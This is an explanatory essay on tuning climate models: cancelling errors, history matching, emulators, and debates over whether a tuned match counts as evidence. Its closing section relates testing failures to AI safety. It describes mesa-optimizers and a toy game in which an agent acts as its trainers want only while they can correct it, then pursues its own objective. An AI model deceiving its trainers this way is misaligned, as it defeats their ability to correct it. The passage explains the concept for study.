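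A test provides weaker evidence when developers use it to choose among versions of a model, even if no one adjusts a parameter to pass it. Suppose a faulty version has a 20% chance of passing because its errors happen to cancel. If developers test only one version, a pass is fairly informative. If they try ten faulty versions with independent chances and keep any that passes, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real versions of a model resemble each other, so the exact figure will differ, but a pass is weaker evidence the more versions a centre tries.

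The timing of the test matters. The Met Office ran its first-hours test of HadGEM3 after it had finalised the model's design, so the result could not have influenced that design. The Holuhraun eruption was similarly useful because the six models had not been selected to reproduce it. Wang and colleagues now want the wider community to adopt the eruption as a standard case. That would probably improve the models, but a match with Holuhraun would no longer be independent support for later ones. Modellers would need to test those against other disturbances, such as the 2020 limits on sulphur in ship fuel, and keep these disturbances out of the tuning.

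Satellites provide some new evidence every year that developers could not have tuned their existing models to match. But the instruments that track Earth's energy imbalance are ageing. Mauritsen and colleagues expect that within about a decade only Libera, which is planned to launch in 2027, will be left in orbit. When they wrote in 2025, there were no formal plans to continue the record after that mission.

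## How to tune without hiding errors

Modellers can look for cancelling errors in a finished model, but they can also tune in a way that makes such errors rarer or easier to see. Tuning by hand achieves neither aim well. In *Process-based climate model development harnessing machine learning*, Hourdin, Williamson and colleagues (2020) report that the French team that prepared a model for CMIP6 spent more than two years on it. They retuned 15 successive versions, each time changing three to ten parameters one by one before trying a new combination. This explores only parameter values near the previous tuning and hides how parameters compensate for each other.

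The invented model's clouds are too few and too bright, so correcting only their cover or only their reflectance worsens the match with observed sunlight. A modeller who changes one parameter at a time will therefore reject both corrections.

### Running many versions at once

A safer approach is to run many versions of the model, each with different values for all the parameters. Modellers call this a perturbed parameter ensemble. To spread a limited number of runs evenly across the parameter ranges, they often use Latin hypercube sampling. For 100 runs, they divide each parameter's range into 100 slices, use every slice once, and combine the slices of different parameters at random.

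Ogura, Shiogama and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness and limitations of parameter tuning in reducing biases of top-of-atmosphere radiation*, used an ensemble to find which errors tuning could remove from the Japanese model MIROC5. They varied ten parameters that affect clouds, convection, turbulence, aerosols and the brightness of snow and ice. From 5,000 random combinations, they picked 56 that should keep the planet's energy close to balance, judging by short runs of the atmosphere model. They ran the coupled model for 30 years with each of the 56 and compared the last 20 years with three sets of satellite observations.

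All 56 versions had a realistic net radiation balance, but in every one, clouds reflected too much sunlight. The excess ranged from 5.8 to 11.8 W/m² in the global average, so tuning could halve the cloud error but not remove it. Every version also absorbed too much sunlight under clear skies, which offset part of the cloud error. A modeller who checked only the net balance would have noticed neither error.

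The regional results were even clearer. Over large areas of the tropical oceans, the model's clouds reflected more than 40 W/m² too much sunlight, while the standard deviation between versions was below 4 W/m² almost everywhere. Around Hawaii, the team sorted the clouds into 42 classes by height and thickness. In 36 of them, all the versions erred in the same direction. The team suspected that the model mixed too little moisture from the lowest layers into the drier air above. When they added a formula for shallow convection to the atmosphere model and rebalanced its radiation, the excess reflection over the tropical oceans shrank.

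In the Arctic, by contrast, the versions differed by more than the size of the error, so tuning could remove it. The most effective parameter was the brightness of snow and ice. This does not prove that the brightness had been wrong, because the effect of clouds on sunlight is the difference between cloudy and clear skies, and changing the brightness of the surface alters that difference even if the clouds stay the same. Adjusting the snow and ice to correct a cloud error could create a new pair of compensating errors.

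An error that appears in every version can be called structural only for the parameters and ranges that the modellers tried. Ogura and colleagues acknowledge that a larger ensemble with more parameters might have produced a wider range of results.

### Emulators

Even a large ensemble leaves most combinations of parameter values untested. Testing every combination of three values for each of ten parameters would take 59,049 runs. Modellers therefore use the runs they have to train an emulator, a fast statistical model that estimates what the full model would produce with other parameter values.

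A common type of emulator, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar parameter values give similar output. It supplies an estimate of the output and a standard deviation. Suppose a model simulates 98 W/m² of reflected sunlight when a parameter is 0.4 and 102 W/m² when it is 0.6. For a value of 0.5, the emulator might estimate 100 W/m² with a standard deviation of 0.5 W/m². For a value of 0.9, far from any run, it might estimate 107 W/m² with a standard deviation of 4 W/m². Modellers can use the standard deviation to avoid rejecting a setting on the basis of an unreliable estimate.

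An emulator takes almost no computing time, so researchers can test a million settings with it. *History matching for exploring and reducing climate model parameter space using observations* (Williamson, Goldstein and colleagues, 2013) uses emulators trained on an ensemble of the British model HadCM3 designed to have 10,000 members. Few centres would have enough computing time to do this with their latest model. They can instead train an emulator mainly on a coarser, faster version and correct it with a few runs of the latest model. In one such case, researchers needed only 16 runs of HadCM3 to emulate its Atlantic overturning circulation.

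### Ruling out bad settings

Modellers could search for the parameter values that best match observations. Tett, Mineter and colleagues did this with HadCM3's atmosphere model in *Can Top-of-Atmosphere Radiation Measurements Constrain Climate Predictions?* (2013). An algorithm adjusted four cloud and convection parameters until the global averages of reflected sunlight and emitted heat matched satellite data. In one set of experiments, they started from 16 different combinations of values, and 15 of the searches succeeded within eight rounds, but the final values varied widely. Some of the tuned versions resembled the standard model, while others were drier in the tropics and warmer everywhere. A modeller who ran only one search would have found a good match without learning that there were others.

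History matching avoids this by eliminating bad settings instead of choosing the best one. It works as follows:

1. Modellers choose the targets, the parameters and a plausible range for each parameter.
2. They run an ensemble that covers these ranges.
3. They train an emulator for each target.
4. They use the emulators to test a very large number of settings, and discard those whose estimated output is too far from the observations.
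5. They run a new ensemble within the remaining settings, train more accurate emulators and repeat the test, sometimes with additional targets. Each repetition is called a wave.

The test in step 4 uses a quantity called implausibility. For a setting x, it is

I(x) = |z − E(x)| / √(V₁ + V₂ + V₃)

where z is the observed value and E(x) is the emulator's estimate. V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the variances (squared standard deviations) of the emulator's error, the observation's error and the model's structural error.

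The structural term comes from a framework that the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001. They treated an observation as the sum of the model's output at its best parameter values, the structural error that remains even at those values, and the measurement error. If modellers don't allow for structural error, they might discard the best parameter values because the output doesn't match the observations exactly.

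Suppose the emulator's estimate differs from the observed radiation by 3 W/m², and the standard deviations are 0.5 W/m² for the emulator, 0.5 for the observation and 1.0 for structural error. The implausibility is then 3 / √(0.25 + 0.25 + 1), or about 2.4. Modellers often set the limit at 3, because at least 95% of any distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean, so they would keep this setting. Without the allowance for structural error, the implausibility would be 3 / √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 4.2, and they would reject the setting.

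| Standard deviation for structural error | Implausibility of a 3 W/m² gap | Largest gap that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 2.1 W/m² |
| 1.0 W/m² | 2.4 | 3.7 W/m² |
| 3.0 W/m² | 1.0 | 9.2 W/m² |

When there are several targets, modellers can require a setting to pass on all of them. *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (2022) describes this as a natural approach.

A low implausibility does not mean that a setting is good, because, as *Semi-automatic tuning of coupled climate models with multiple intrinsic timescales* (2022) points out, it can also result from a large uncertainty in the denominator. Modellers therefore describe the remaining settings as "not ruled out yet". In the invented cloud model, history matching with sunlight as the only target would keep a band of settings around the curve C × R = 0.12. This band includes both the wrong pair, 0.30 and 0.40,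 and the true one, so later evidence about cloud cover can still distinguish them.

### An error that tuning could remove

If a new target eliminates every remaining setting, the model cannot match all the targets within the chosen tolerances. Williamson, Blaker and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and removing structural biases in climate models with history matching*, propose this as a practical test for structural error. Where modellers locate the error depends on the order in which they apply the targets. If they first require a realistic global temperature and then find no setting with a realistic ocean current, they will attribute the error to the current. They should therefore start with the targets that matter most.

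The team tried the method on the current that circles Antarctica, which is too strong in the standard version of HadCM3. The measured flow is 134 million cubic metres per second, give or take 15 million. In the CMIP3 models, it ranged from −6 to 336 million, and only two models agreed with the measurements. Oceanographers had classed several of HadCM3's errors in ocean circulation as structural biases.

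Volunteers had run HadCM3 on their home computers with different values of 27 atmosphere and ocean parameters, and more than 3,500 versions had completed 120 simulated years. Four targets for global temperature and rainfall had already ruled out 56% of the parameter space. Adding the current as a fifth target, with no allowance for structural error, left 4.3% of the original space. Some of the remaining versions had both a realistic current and a plausible global climate, so the excessive current was not a structural error after all.

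The researchers examined one of these versions more closely. It also had more realistic Atlantic currents, and its salinity, winds and rainfall were better in most regions. This suggests that the improvement in the current didn't just come from a new compensating error. But the North Pacific became much colder than observed, by more than 5 °C in places, and they did not claim to have found the best version of HadCM3. When they added North Atlantic sea temperatures as a target, about 1% of the original parameter space remained. One error near the Gulf Stream barely changed, and they attributed it to the coarse grid.

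Modellers would probably not have found this version by adjusting ocean parameters alone. Williamson and colleagues had to vary certain ocean and atmosphere parameters together to satisfy the targets.

### Starting with single clouds

History matching can still leave compensating errors if all the targets are global or regional averages. In the first part of the two-part work on the French model, Couvreux, Hourdin and colleagues (2021) propose using individual processes to restrict the parameters before running the global model. They compare single-column runs with large-eddy simulations, whose grid is fine enough to resolve clouds.

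The second part of the work applies this to low clouds. Its test cases include a nearly cloudless day over the Great Plains, fair-weather cumulus over Oklahoma, raining trade-wind clouds, and a sheet of stratocumulus that breaks up over the Pacific. The targets are near-surface temperature and humidity, cloud cover, and cloud height. The team tightened the implausibility limit as the emulators improved, from 3 in the first four waves to 2.5 in the next three and 2 after that.

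They first varied three parameters. After 20 waves, only 0.56% of the parameter space remained, and it included the values that the team chose by hand for CMIP6. To check whether this helped the global model, they ran it 45 times with settings from the original ranges and 45 times with settings that had passed. The average effect of clouds on sunlight at a given latitude varied by about 30 W/m² across the original set, but by less than 10 W/m² across the set that had passed. The team achieved this without using any global observations, and single-column runs don't need a supercomputer.

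The method also distinguished errors caused by poor tuning from those caused by the limits of the grid. When the team allowed an error of only 12% in cloud height, about the thickness of one model layer, no setting passed on the standard 79-layer grid, but some passed on a finer 95-layer grid. The team then let six more parameters vary, and some settings passed even on the standard grid. On the finer grid, some still passed when the tolerance was just 3%.

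In this second experiment, one of the hand-tuned CMIP6 values, which sets the height at which the model compares a rising plume with the air around it, fell outside the acceptable range. Hourdin and colleagues conclude that the CMIP6 tuning was probably not the best available. Developers had kept the other six parameters fixed because they could not explore so many at once, so the hand-tuned value may have been compensating for errors in those fixed values.

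This approach doesn't prevent compensation in the global model. The single-column tests left a wide range of possible values for the threshold at which cloud water turns into rain, so modellers can still adjust it to change the radiation balance. The team also deliberately aimed for an imbalance of 2.5 W/m² in the atmosphere model, although they estimated the real one at 0.5 to 1 W/m², because they knew that this gave the right sea temperature in the coupled model. An energy leak of about 0.5 W/m² may explain part of the difference. Process-based tuning limits which cloud errors such an adjustment can mask, but modellers still have to find and repair the leak.

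### Keeping more than one version

A modelling centre usually contributes only one or two tuned versions of its model to an international comparison, which leaves out much of the uncertainty in the parameters. In *Toward machine-assisted tuning avoiding the underestimation of uncertainty in climate change projections*, Hourdin, Ferster and colleagues (2023) used automatic tuning to select several versions of one model that were all consistent with observations of the present climate but produced different amounts of future warming.

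Modelling centres can help reveal errors that a single tuning hides by publishing several acceptable versions of a model. Other researchers can then test these versions against evidence that the centre did not use, such as the clouds around a volcanic eruption. But the range of warming among the versions does not cover the full uncertainty, because they share the same equations and therefore the same structural errors.

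### Machine-assisted tuning since 2025

Automatic calibration has become more common as models have grown more complex. Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model*, applied history matching with an emulator to the atmosphere component of ICON. The ensemble Kalman filter instead runs the full model with many parameter sets over a series of short periods and updates the values based on the mismatch with observations. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) reports that this avoids emulator errors, but also describes equifinality as a fundamental and often overlooked problem in calibration.

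Yang and colleagues address structural error by excluding targets that the model cannot match. They ran 100 versions of the American atmosphere model CAM6, in which a neural network calculates warm rain formation, and used averages over bands of latitude as targets. Their program first finds the two parameters that affect each target most. It then checks whether any values of those two parameters satisfy all the targets that depend on them. If none do, it removes the target that conflicts with the most others and tries again. Finally, it combines the results for all the parameter pairs.

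The first round reduced the parameter space to about 0.29% of its original size. In the second round, the team found a version with smaller typical errors across latitudes than the standard CAM6 in every quantity they checked. The standard model still had a smaller error in the global average of emitted heat, because it emitted too much near 40°N and too little elsewhere, and these errors cancelled. Tuning only to the global average would therefore have favoured the standard model.

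Excluding a faulty target stops the parameters from compensating for its error, but it also means that nothing in the tuning limits how large that error becomes. The team left out total cloud cover and cloud water from the beginning because CAM has well-known structural errors in both. Their best version was more accurate than the default model in everything except total cloud cover. Modellers should therefore keep checking the excluded quantities and report them. The program makes this easier by recording which targets it removed.

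Language models can now also help write the formulas. Lamb (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?*, asked ten language models to develop formulas for how cloud droplets collide and form rain. She used 819 detailed simulations as the reference and kept back 100 of them for the final test. Each language model produced ten formulas and revised them over four rounds using automatic feedback. Of the 100 final formulas, 19 predicted the mass of rain better than the best published physical formula, but only two still did after Lamb retuned that formula to the same simulations.

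Retuning also reduced or removed the advantage of several neural networks over older formulas. A new formula can appear more realistic only because someone fitted it to the test conditions and left the older one with its old parameter values. A fair comparison requires tuning both as well as possible. Lamb warns that even then, the ranking may change once each formula interacts with the rest of a climate model.

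### Where these methods can fail

History matching requires modellers to specify the size of the structural error before they look for it, which seems circular. Williamson and colleagues suggest treating the structural term as the error modellers are willing to tolerate, and repeating the search with different tolerances. A search that rules out every setting then shows only that, for a given tolerance, none comes within a certain distance of all the targets. This is a reasonable answer, but the choice of tolerance can decide whether the method detects an error at all.

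For example, suppose the modellers tune the invented model whose reflectance is stuck at 0.40 to match both sunlight and cloud cover, with standard deviations of 2 W/m² and 0.04 and a limit of 3 standard deviations. The sunlight target allows a cover between 0.26 and 0.34, and the cover target allows 0.28 to 0.52. The modellers keep the values in both ranges, 0.28 to 0.34, and see no conflict, although the true cover is 0.40. If they halve both standard deviations, the ranges shrink to 0.28 to 0.32 and 0.34 to 0.46, which no longer overlap, so the structural error becomes visible.

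A generous tolerance can also give bad targets more influence. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues widened the accepted mismatch from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations and loosened their initial filter. Many useful observations then no longer excluded anything. A single rainfall target in the Southern Ocean, which the stricter settings had filtered out, now determined the value of an ice-cloud parameter. As a result, the amount of heat trapped by clouds near 50°N became even less realistic.

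When no setting passes, the search may have missed a very small acceptable region. If observations restrict each of five parameters to 5% of its range, the acceptable region is 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003%, of the original space. A million random settings would, on average, contain fewer than one that passes. Yang's program therefore repeats a failed search with about a hundred times as many settings before attributing the failure to the model.

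Researchers can test a calibration method by using one of the model's own runs in place of observations, so that they know the correct parameter values. Yang's team did this ten times, and the method never excluded the true values. But a model can always match its own output, so the test includes no structural error. It shows that the method can recover parameters in a perfect model, which is easier than tuning an imperfect model to real observations.

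Process-based tuning has a similar weakness, because its reference, a large-eddy simulation, is itself a model with simplified formulas for the smallest eddies and for droplets and rain. Couvreux and colleagues argue that these simulations still reproduce the motions inside clouds accurately, and they chose low clouds partly because the simulations are well tested there. They estimated the error of the reference from the spread within an ensemble of large-eddy simulations. This spread leaves out any error that all the simulations share, and single-column tuning would pass such an error on to the climate model.

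## How much confidence a tuned match deserves

Even a carefully tuned model can contain undiscovered errors, so anyone who relies on its projections has to decide how much confidence its match with observations deserves. Many climate scientists hold that a match produced by tuning provides no evidence for the model. Randall and Wood took this position in the IPCC's 2007 report, writing that agreement with an observation cannot build confidence in a model that modellers tuned to it.

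### The argument against using data twice

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An observation supports a model only if a bad model would probably have failed to match it.
2. Modellers who tune to an observation adjust the parameters until the model matches it.
3. They can do this with a bad model as easily as with a good one.
4. The match therefore does not support the model, and modellers must test it against other data.

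Philosophers call the forbidden practice double-counting. The first premise is hard to dispute. The second describes thorough tuning, but real tuning is often looser. In 2016, RealClimate pointed out that the CMIP5 models' warming trends for 1900–1999 ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 °C, far too wide a spread to support the claim that nearly every model had been calibrated precisely to the twentieth-century record.

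The third premise is the weakest, because tuning can fail. Ogura and colleagues tried 56 versions of MIROC5, and in every one the clouds reflected too much sunlight. A match is therefore some evidence in favour of a model that could have failed in this way.

### The Bayesian reply

The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, reject the rule against double-counting altogether. They use the Bayesian account of evidence, in which an observation E supports hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ if E is more probable under H₁. The strength of the support is the likelihood ratio:

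Pr(E | H₁) / Pr(E | H₂)

Nothing in this ratio depends on whether somebody also used E to choose parameter values.

Steele and Werndl illustrate this with two simple models, a straight line y = αt + β and a curve y = αt² + β, both with random errors. α and β can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each model has 16 versions. The probability of the data under the line is an average over its versions, weighted by how plausible each version was beforehand:

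Pr(E | line) = Σ Pr(E | version) × Pr(version | line)

Suppose that two models, a line and a curve, are tuned to three observations: y is 3, 5 and 7 at times 1, 2 and 3. The errors have a standard deviation of 1, and all versions of the models were equally plausible before the data were considered. The best version of the line, y = 2t + 1, fits perfectly, while the best version of the curve, y = t² + 1, gives 2, 5 and 10. Averaged over all versions, the data are about 250 times as probable under the line as under the curve. The same three observations have been used both to choose the parameter values and to support the line over the curve.

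Climate scientists already reason this way. In 2002, Harvey and Kaufmann used the record of past temperatures to estimate aerosol forcing and climate sensitivity in two groups of simple models. One group included both natural and human influences on the climate, and the other included only human influences. All the best-fitting versions included natural influences, so the temperature record supported including them and narrowed the range for aerosol forcing.

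A model can also lose support if it needs implausible parameter values to match observations. If it reproduces past warming only with far more aerosol cooling than physical estimates suggest, that warming is stronger evidence for a rival model that reproduces it with moderate aerosol cooling.

Steele and Werndl acknowledge that the reply has limits. It concerns whether evidence raises confidence in one model relative to another, not whether that confidence is high enough to act on. It also doesn't allow anyone to count the same evidence twice. A detective who suspects a guest because of an earring found at the scene cannot then cite the earring as further proof. Similarly, developers who chose their formulas with past warming in mind have already used some of its value as evidence.

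We may also learn little about a much warmer climate from past data, and every model under comparison may be wrong. Allowing for that last possibility requires the probability of the data if none of the models is right, which is very hard to estimate. Steele and Werndl point out that setting aside part of the past data solves none of these problems.

In their later paper, *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, Steele and Werndl (2016) give somewhat more credit to the case for separate data, finding that some statistical methods support parts of it. The main one is cross-validation, in which researchers fit a model to some of the data, score it on the rest, and repeat this with different data left out.

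### Why a prediction may count for more

Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, defends a weaker version of the rule. He accepts that tuning is unavoidable but argues that, under conditions that climate models meet, a successful prediction supports a model more than a match built in during development. He reasons that some of the features that make a model good are hard to detect directly. A model that represents clouds well and one that only imitates their overall effect may look the same after tuning, but the first is more likely to predict something new correctly.

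Frisch also puts his claim in Bayesian terms, so he doesn't have to reject Steele and Werndl's framework. In his view, a prediction has special value because it is a sign of hidden quality.

Climate models have made some successful predictions. RealClimate describes a study that compared 17 projections with the warming that followed. The projections came from models published between 1970 and 2007, and 14 of them were statistically indistinguishable from the observed warming. Nobody could have tuned the models to those later temperatures. But the test covers only global temperature, and over short periods natural variability makes it fairly easy to pass.

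### Testing both views on two offsetting errors

The invented cloud model can show where these views differ. One version has the correct reflectance of 0.30, and the other has a faulty formula that always gives 0.40. Modellers tune the cloud cover in each version until it matches the observed sunlight of about 41 W/m², which they know to within 2 W/m². Tuning gives the correct version a cloud cover of 0.40 and the faulty version a cover of 0.30. The table shows how strongly different observations favour the correct version.

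| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Match with sunlight, if any cover from 0 to 1 was equally plausible | 1.3 |
| Match with sunlight, if other evidence put the cover at 0.40 ± 0.04 | 20 |
| Change in sunlight when cover falls by 0.04, measured to within 0.5 W/m² | 40 |
| Change in sunlight when cover falls by 10% | 1 |

In the first row, the match is almost worthless as evidence. The rule against double-counting implies this, and so does the Bayesian calculation, because both versions can match easily when cloud cover is chosen freely. In the second row, modellers still use the sunlight for tuning, but the match is now good evidence because the faulty version can match only with a cloud cover 2.5 standard deviations from the independent estimate. This is also a reason to restrict parameters with single-process tests before tuning the whole model.

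The last two rows are predictions that nobody tuned. The first is the strongest evidence in the table because the two versions respond differently, while the second is worthless as evidence because their errors still cancel. A new observation is therefore useful only if the hypotheses predict different results for it.

Steele and Werndl therefore seem right that tuning does not by itself cancel the value of evidence. But the calculation was possible only because the example specifies the fault, and modellers can't do the same for a fault they haven't thought of. Frisch's point matters for such faults because modellers can test a prediction without knowing what might be wrong, and new conditions may expose an unknown pair of offsetting errors.

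### Can anyone trace an error to its source?

A good match might also mislead because it supports the model only as a whole. In 2010, the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that modellers cannot work out how much each part of a climate model contributes to its successes and failures. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons:

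- The parts interact while the model runs, so the effect of a cloud formula depends on everything around it. They call this fuzzy modularity.
- Developers add improvised fixes, or kludges, which make the current version work but may fail in a later one.
- Developers build new parts around old ones, which makes the old choices hard to change. This is generative entrenchment.

As a result, a test bears on the whole model rather than on any one part, which is known as confirmation holism. As evidence, Lenhard and Winsberg cite early intercomparison projects that tried to explain the differences between models and largely failed.

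Tuning fits this description well. The European Centre's model, for example, mixed stable night air too much, and the error stayed entrenched for about twenty years because reducing the mixing made forecasts worse.

But the Centre eventually identified errors that the mixing had been offsetting, and O'Loughlin describes other successes. Scientists at NCAR ran their model nearly 300 times to find out why new emissions data made its surface too warm, and traced most of the problem to the formulas that produce clouds. In 1995, Gleckler and colleagues examined 15 atmosphere models and found that the energy balance in some implied that the ocean carried heat in the wrong direction in much of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected the clouds, and when they replaced the models' cloud effects with observed ones, the implied direction became correct.

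Pitari and colleagues made a more exact diagnosis in a smaller comparison of four models, which simulated how spraying sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere affects ozone. One model behaved differently at high altitudes, and they traced this to the fact that it left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of the resulting particles.

O'Loughlin suggests that the early projects had trouble partly for a social reason. The first large project included 31 modelling groups, whose models differed in many ways at once, and only the people who had built each model knew it well.

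These cases refute the claim that nobody can trace errors. They are less reassuring about compensating errors, because each investigation began with a visible disagreement, and two errors that cancel produce no such disagreement until a test separates them. Holism is therefore best read as a warning that a whole model's match with observations is weak evidence that any single formula is right, unless somebody has also tested that formula.

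### Adequate for a purpose

All climate models are wrong in some respects, so it makes little sense to ask whether observations show that one is true. The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that scientists should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Steele and Werndl give the example of predicting the change in global mean temperature over the next fifty years to within 0.5 degrees, for a given emission scenario.

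Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, contrasts this with the "mirror view", on which a model is better the more closely and completely it represents the climate. The difference matters for the CMIP6 models, many of which did well on the usual range of tests but warmed more than other evidence made plausible.

Researchers then tried a narrower test, comparing modeled with observed warming from 1981 to 2017, when greenhouse gases rose and other influences changed little. Many of the "hot" models did poorly, and the IPCC relied on studies that gave such models less weight when it estimated future warming. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) points out that scientists still used these models for some other variables.

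On this view, compensating errors are harmless if they still cancel accurately enough for the user's purpose, in the quantity and under the conditions that matter to it. A modeller who wants a control run with a steady temperature can accept clouds that are too few and too bright. So can a forecaster who only needs tomorrow's average temperature, if the errors have cancelled reliably in similar weather. The same model may be inadequate for projecting how clouds respond to warming. In the invented example, the faulty model overstates the loss of reflected sunlight by a little over 1 W/m² when cloud cover falls by 0.04. That error is acceptable to a user who can tolerate 2 W/m², but not to one who can tolerate only 0.5 W/m².

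This standard is more useful than asking for truth, but it is also more demanding, because each purpose needs its own evaluation and experts can reasonably disagree about which tests are relevant. The obstacles Parker (2024) lists in *Model Evaluation* also include limited observations and the difficulty of seeing how a complex model works. Users can often establish only that the errors have cancelled in the available tests, not that they will keep cancelling in a climate nobody has observed.

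### What agreement among models adds

Condorcet's jury theorem formalizes the intuition that dozens of models giving the same answer are unlikely to all be wrong, but it assumes that the models err independently and that each is right more than half the time. Suppose 11 models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether summer rainfall in a region will increase. If each has an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 92% of the time. If all 11 share the same code and always give the same answer, the figure is only 70%. If a common bias lowers each model's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, even if the models are otherwise independent.

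Climate models are not independent, because some are variants of one another. Parker reports that the effective number of independent models in a CMIP round may be only about a dozen. The IPCC marks on its maps where at least 80% of the models agree on the direction of a change and at least two thirds show a significant change, but it does not treat this agreement as a measure of confidence.

The evidence is even weaker when models share a tuning target. Models tuned to the same radiation balance will agree on it whether or not their clouds are right. Agreement on a quantity that no model was tuned to match is more informative, but it can still come from a shared error. For example, nearly all models make tropical low clouds too bright.

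Parker suggests another use for agreement among models. Independent models of middling reliability would often disagree, so if they nearly all agree on many questions of the same kind, they are probably either mostly right or mostly wrong. Scientists then need other evidence, such as physical theory, to rule out that the models are mostly wrong. This inference holds only if the models are sufficiently independent, and shared tuning can make them less so.

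When newer models have finer grids and fewer programming errors but project changes similar to those of older models, the older models' coarser grids and extra programming errors probably did not cause the earlier result. The comparison does not test for faults that both generations share.

### What tuning leaves standing

Tuning casts real doubt on some conclusions, such as those about a model's climate sensitivity that are based on how well it matches total past warming, or those about its cloud response that are based on how well it matches today's radiation balance.

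The basic physics of greenhouse warming does not depend on these matches. Scientists know from the physics of radiation that greenhouse gases reduce the heat escaping to space, and that a planet that absorbs more energy than it emits must warm. Parker notes that observed changes and evidence about past climates also support the expectation of further warming. Tuning affects estimates of how much and how fast the planet will warm, along with most regional detail.

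Attribution of past warming to human activity also survives well, because it relies on patterns as well as totals. Researchers simulate how temperatures would change across the globe and over time if only one influence, such as greenhouse gases, had varied. They do the same for other influences and then look for the weights that best fit the observations:

observed change ≈ a × greenhouse pattern + b × aerosol pattern + c × natural pattern

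Finally, they check whether natural variability could explain what is left over. Suppose that greenhouse gases caused 1.5 °C of warming, but a model is twice as sensitive as it should be and simulates 3.0 °C. If the pattern is otherwise right, the fit multiplies the simulated warming by 0.5, and the estimated contribution is still 1.5 °C. This is why, as Knutti argued in reply to Schwartz, the case for human influence does not depend on the models' match with total warming.

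The method still depends on models for the shapes of the patterns, and two influences with similar patterns are hard to separate. So the IPCC's estimate of the warming from greenhouse gases since the late nineteenth century is wide, at 1.0 to 2.0 °C. But its estimate for natural influences is close to zero.

Statistical work supports the same conclusion. In 2018, Folland and colleagues reconstructed global temperatures from 1891 to 2015 using a regression on known human and natural influences instead of a climate model's simulated warming. They also left out each period of slow warming in turn and predicted it from the rest of the record, generally with success.

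In 2013, the philosopher Joel Katzav argued that researchers had not done enough to rule out a larger role for natural variability, whose size they estimate mainly from simulations. He conceded that there might be good evidence for some human contribution. His objection is about how well models simulate variability, a problem that tuning the average climate neither causes nor solves.

### What to ask about a tuned model

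A user who has to judge a particular model can learn more from its developers' choices than from an overall score. These questions cover the main ones:

- **What did the developers tune to, and what else did they know?** A result can influence the choice of a formula even if nobody adjusts a parameter to match it.
- **Could the tuning have failed?** A match means more if independent evidence had already restricted the parameters, and less if they ended up at implausible values.
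- **How large are the errors in the parts?** A global average should come with separate figures for regions, for sunlight and heat, and for different types of cloud.
- **Has the model passed a test of its response to a change?** The best tests use a disturbance that played no part in tuning or in choosing between versions.
- **Do the models that agree share code, formulas or targets?** If they do, the user should count them as fewer models.
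- **What is the model for, and how accurate does it have to be?** The user then needs a reason to expect that any remaining errors will still cancel under those conditions. If nobody can give one, the projection needs a wider margin of error than the match with today's climate suggests.

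## Which failures of testing need no goal inside the system

Researchers in AI safety worry that some AI systems might try to pass a test by recognising it and behaving well only while it lasts. A climate model cannot do this, but it can pass a test for the wrong reasons and fail later. It helps to separate failures that need a goal inside the tested system from failures that don't, because they call for different tests.

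### Who does the optimizing

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish the purpose for which somebody optimized a system from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it does no searching itself, although its designer searched through possible tools for one that would keep water in a bottle.

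On this account, whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour, because one can describe any object as maximizing something. One could describe a bottle cap, for instance, as perfectly successful at behaving like a bottle cap.

A tuned climate model, like the bottle cap, has been optimized but is not an optimizer. The modelling team is an optimizer because it compares versions and keeps those that best match the observations, and so is any algorithm that does the comparing. The finished model only calculates the next state of the atmosphere and ocean from the present one. It does not generate several climates and pick the one closest to the satellite data.

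Changing the target shows that the modellers, not the model, carry out the search. Suppose that satellite scientists discover an error of 2 W/m² in their measurement of reflected sunlight. Rerunning the same code gives the same output as before, and the model changes only when the modellers retune it to the corrected value. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a formal definition on a similar idea, that agents are, roughly, systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. If a parameter that used to brighten clouds began to dim them, the modellers would start adjusting it in the opposite direction, while the model would go on using whatever value they had given it.

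Machine learning makes the question harder, because a training algorithm can in principle produce a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such an internal optimizer a "mesa-optimizer." They do not think that image classifiers are generally internal optimizers, although training optimizes them heavily. They compare both outcomes to products of evolution. Plants evolved fixed responses that worked in the past, while humans evolved brains that search for plans, sometimes in pursuit of aims that don't help spread their genes.

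### Sorting the failures

| Failure | What causes it | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling errors | Tuning accepts any combination that matches the target | Checking the parts, or another quantity |
| Overfitting | Parameters fit noise in the data | New data of the same kind |
| Changed conditions | A relationship in the data stops holding | Data from the new conditions |
| Reused tests | Developers keep the versions that pass | A test that nobody used for selection |
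| Underspecification | Training returns one of many equally good solutions | Training several copies and comparing them in new conditions |
| Response to a recognised test | The system represents the test and favours a certain result | Changing what the system has learned about the test while the task stays the same |

Only the failure in the last row requires something like a goal inside the system. In the others, the people or algorithms doing the selecting do all the optimizing. For example, if a centre reuses a test on enough faulty versions, one is likely to pass, even though none of them has passing as a goal.

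Hubinger and colleagues use an invented game to explain the last row. An agent starts in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. It plays five rounds, and the trainers correct it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first round, they replace its objective and it reaches B only once, whereas if it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times.

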